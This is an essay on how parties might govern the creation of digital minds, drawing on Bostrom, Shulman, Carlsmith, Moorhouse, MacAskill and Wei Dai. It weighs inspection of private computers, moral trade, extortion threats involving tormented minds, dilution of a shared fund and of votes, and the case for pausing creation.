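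The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that people can build very capable AI without creating minds. In *Thoughts on AGI consciousness / sentience*, he argues that an AI able to invent new technology on its own will have to learn better ways of planning and brainstorming, and so will have to examine its own thinking. He expects this to make it conscious, whether or not anyone wants it to be. If he is right, a ban on digital minds would also ban the most capable AI, and few parties would sign it. But his argument depends partly on his expectation that such AI will work much as the brain does, and other designs may not need the same kind of self-awareness.

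A tax on signs of moral status also gives makers a reason to hide them, as the essay notes. Makers who treated every mind well would still have to pay it. Parties that object only to mistreatment could instead require a licence and charge nothing for creating minds that live well.

### Looking inside private computers

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Byrnes predicts that people will eventually be able to run sentient minds on a consumer GPU, the kind of chip used for video games. He thinks this makes it harder to imagine a good future along liberal lines. Liberals want to protect children while leaving most of family life private, and they can often do both because an abused child may have bruises, miss school or tell a friend. A tormented mind on a bedroom computer might give no outward sign.

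Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can hold a digital mind, which includes monitoring privately owned computers. They propose something like child protection services. Even this might not be enough, because they think a powerful AI could create and abuse other minds within its own thoughts.

Suppose there are a billion private computers that could run a mind, and one in a million is being used to torment one. An inspection program detects all 1,000 cases but also raises false alarms on 0.1 per cent of the other computers. About a million innocent owners then come under suspicion, and only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Responding to every alarm with a police raid would be intolerable. But if the 1,000 victims run at a thousand times human speed, together they experience a million years of torment every year. Preventing that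 may justify a million extra inspections if the inspections are mild enough.

Bostrom and Shulman describe a way to make inspections less intrusive. A digital inspector could have full access to a computer, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of everything else. Anyone could read its source code to check that it did no more than this. Such an inspector would protect the owner's privacy better than a human official would, though they add that new uses of cryptography might make some crimes easier to hide.

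Whoever controls the list of crimes would still have enormous power, because they could change the inspectors' instructions to search for hidden prayers as well as hidden torture. The inspectors might also be moral patients. If so, the parties would have made a billion minds to watch over the others, and would need some way to show that they were treating the inspectors well.

Privacy matters more for a bedroom computer than for most of what a party does in its galaxy, because people need some privacy to think, love and make mistakes. A government running a billion minds around a distant star has a weaker claim to privacy, much like a factory owner. The parties could inspect large installations regularly and search homes only when they had specific grounds for suspicion. This would miss some victims on home computers, and the parties would have to decide how many they would tolerate to keep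 homes private.

### Paying makers to do better

The neighbours could also offer the maker something in return for treating the new beings better. Moral trade is an exchange that each side accepts because it improves the world by that side's own values. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a minority who care about digital minds could buy large improvements in those minds' welfare, even if most people care little about them, provided the improvements are cheap.

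Suppose the Revellers plan to create a million gladiators. A design that feels pain would take 10 units of energy, and a painless one would take 12. The Revellers don't care which they use, so they choose the one that takes less energy. The Ascetics would give up 50 units to prevent the pain. If the Ascetics give the Revellers 5 units to use the painless design, the Revellers come out 3 units ahead and the Ascetics are 45 units better off by their own standards. The gladiators then fight without pain, and the two groups don't have to agree on whether the gladiators matter.

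The Ascetics would still need an inspector to check that they had got what they paid for. The price would also be much higher if the Revellers wanted the pain to be real. It seems wrong for the gladiators' relief to depend on whether a neighbour can afford it. If the gladiators have a claim not to suffer, the Revellers should respect it without being paid.

A party could create victims because its neighbours will pay to save them. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a similar case, buying a caged bird to set it free. This makes things worse if the seller uses the money to catch two more birds. In another of their examples, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not, so she threatens to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources. Whether or not Bob pays, he is likely to think the world would have been better without Alice.

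Suppose the Revellers have lost interest in gladiators and just want more energy. They threaten to create a million minds in torment unless the Ascetics hand over 20 units of energy. Preparing the threat uses 1 unit of the Revellers' energy, and carrying it out would use another 2. They have bound themselves to carry it out if the Ascetics refuse.

| What happens | Revellers | Ascetics | Minds in torment |
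|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | None |
| Threat, and the Ascetics pay | +19 | −20 | None |
| Threat, and the Ascetics refuse | −3 | −50 | One million |

If the Revellers are sure that the Ascetics will refuse, they have no reason to make the threat. But the Ascetics might pay out of compassion, and the Revellers can expect to profit if they think the chance of this is more than about 14 per cent. At 20 per cent, they would gain 1.4 units on average, even though they would carry out four threats in every five.

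The Ascetics would do best to become known for never giving in to threats. But once the Revellers have made the threat, the Ascetics lose 50 units by refusing and only 20 by giving in, so they will be tempted to make an exception. If the Ascetics refuse in order to deter future threats, a million minds will suffer for a policy they had no part in choosing.

The Ascetics could tell a trade from a threat by asking what the Revellers would have done if nobody else cared about the gladiators' pain. In the trade, the Revellers would still have made gladiators who feel pain, because that design was cheaper, while in the threat they would have made no gladiators at all. This test is hard to apply, because a party that hopes for payment can pretend to enjoy cruelty. It might be safer for the Ascetics to invent cheaper painless designs and give them away, since this would help gladiators everywhere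 without paying anyone for each victim.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think threats could ruin a future that otherwise went well. On views that give bad things more weight than good ones, carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value even if it took only a small share of the parties' resources. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so may lose much of what they have to less scrupulous people. A reliable ban on tormenting minds would stop the Revellers from using torment as a threat, and the Ascetics could then safely pay for improvements beyond what the ban required. But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every party would accept a legal system that prevented threats, or that it would last, and parties that expect to gain from threats have a reason to stay out.

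### Who provides for the newcomers

A party could also gain resources by creating minds if each new mind had a claim on a common fund. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Suppose two parties have 500 members each, and a common fund of a million units a year is split equally, so everyone gets 1,000. A human needs 100 to live. One party then creates 999,000 digital minds. Everyone now gets 1 unit, which may be plenty for a digital mind but would leave a human to starve. That party, including its new minds, now receives 99.95 per cent of the fund.

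Dividing the fund according to need would not help the humans. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, in which case giving it to the digital minds would provide 120 times as much life. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay similarly worries that someone could produce vast numbers of the simplest entity that qualifies for rights.

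The obvious answer is that makers should support their creations from their own allotments. A party could create as many minds as its galaxy could support, but would get no extra stars for them. Makers might also have to post the bond that Shulman and Bostrom suggest for very prolific parents, or apply for a permit under a quota. A bond would also protect the new minds, because their maker would have to set aside enough to support them before creating them.

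A maker may cheat, go bankrupt or underestimate what its minds will need. The neighbours have argued that a created being has claims of its own, so they can't abandon it when its maker fails to provide for it. Most countries expect parents to support their children, and the state provides some help if the parents don't. The parties could similarly guarantee every mind a minimum level of support and recover the cost from the party that made it, if that party can still pay.

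Voting raises a harder version of the same problem. If the settlement gives every mind a vote, a party can win any vote by making more minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who copies themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. This would stop a party from gaining votes by copying, but a billion copies sharing one vote with their maker could hardly use it to protect themselves from that maker. They would still need an independent guardian or a right, whatever their number, to challenge their treatment.

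### Waiting

Many of these problems would be easier to solve if the parties understood digital minds before making them. In another comment on Carlsmith's essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai says he thinks it would be better to wait before handing over resources to AIs with different values, since people can always do so later. Otherwise, our descendants might discover what they ought to do with the universe after millions of years of study, but control only a small part of it because people had already handed over the rest.

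Carlsmith replies that the same argument would let a few programmers keep all the power until they had finished thinking. Dai answers that other people would not trust the programmers, and that the programmers should not trust themselves either, because many apparently idealistic people have refused to give up power.

The argument seems stronger when it is about creating minds, because all the parties can wait together without taking anything from each other. They could still fill an empty galaxy later, but once it was full, they would have to kill or relocate its inhabitants to undo the decision. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai adds that learning to treat AI systems well may depend on understanding consciousness, a notoriously hard problem. He thinks that without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades, people will probably fail to solve this or another serious problem that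 AI raises.

The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* defines the loss from waiting as the value people give up by delaying the efficient use of the universe's resources, an idea from a 2003 paper by Bostrom. If a total utilitarian party could run a trillion happy minds, it would lose a trillion years of happy life for each year it waited.

That is an enormous loss, but a small part of what the party hopes for. If its galaxy could support minds for a billion years, a delay of fifty years would lose it 0.000005 per cent of the total. A total utilitarian should accept this for even a slightly better chance of avoiding a mistake that would last for the rest of the billion years. People with more ordinary hopes may lose a much larger share of what they hope for. Someone of sixty who wants to create a digital companion, or to see the first worshippers in a new galaxy, may not live another fifty years.

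The parties would also struggle to define which kinds of creation must wait. Few people would agree to stop having children while philosophers studied consciousness. The parties could exempt human children because people already know a great deal about what they need, but a party made up of digital minds might object to being the only one that had to stop reproducing. The parties would need inspectors during the delay, because without them those who kept the promise would fall behind those who broke it.

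Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky's main advice about creating AI moral patients with different values was to wait until people are much better prepared. Carlsmith agrees, but worries that people will need a better plan because somebody will probably go ahead anyway. The parties would also have to agree in advance on when to stop waiting. Otherwise a party that never wanted digital minds to exist could keep delaying by raising new questions to study.
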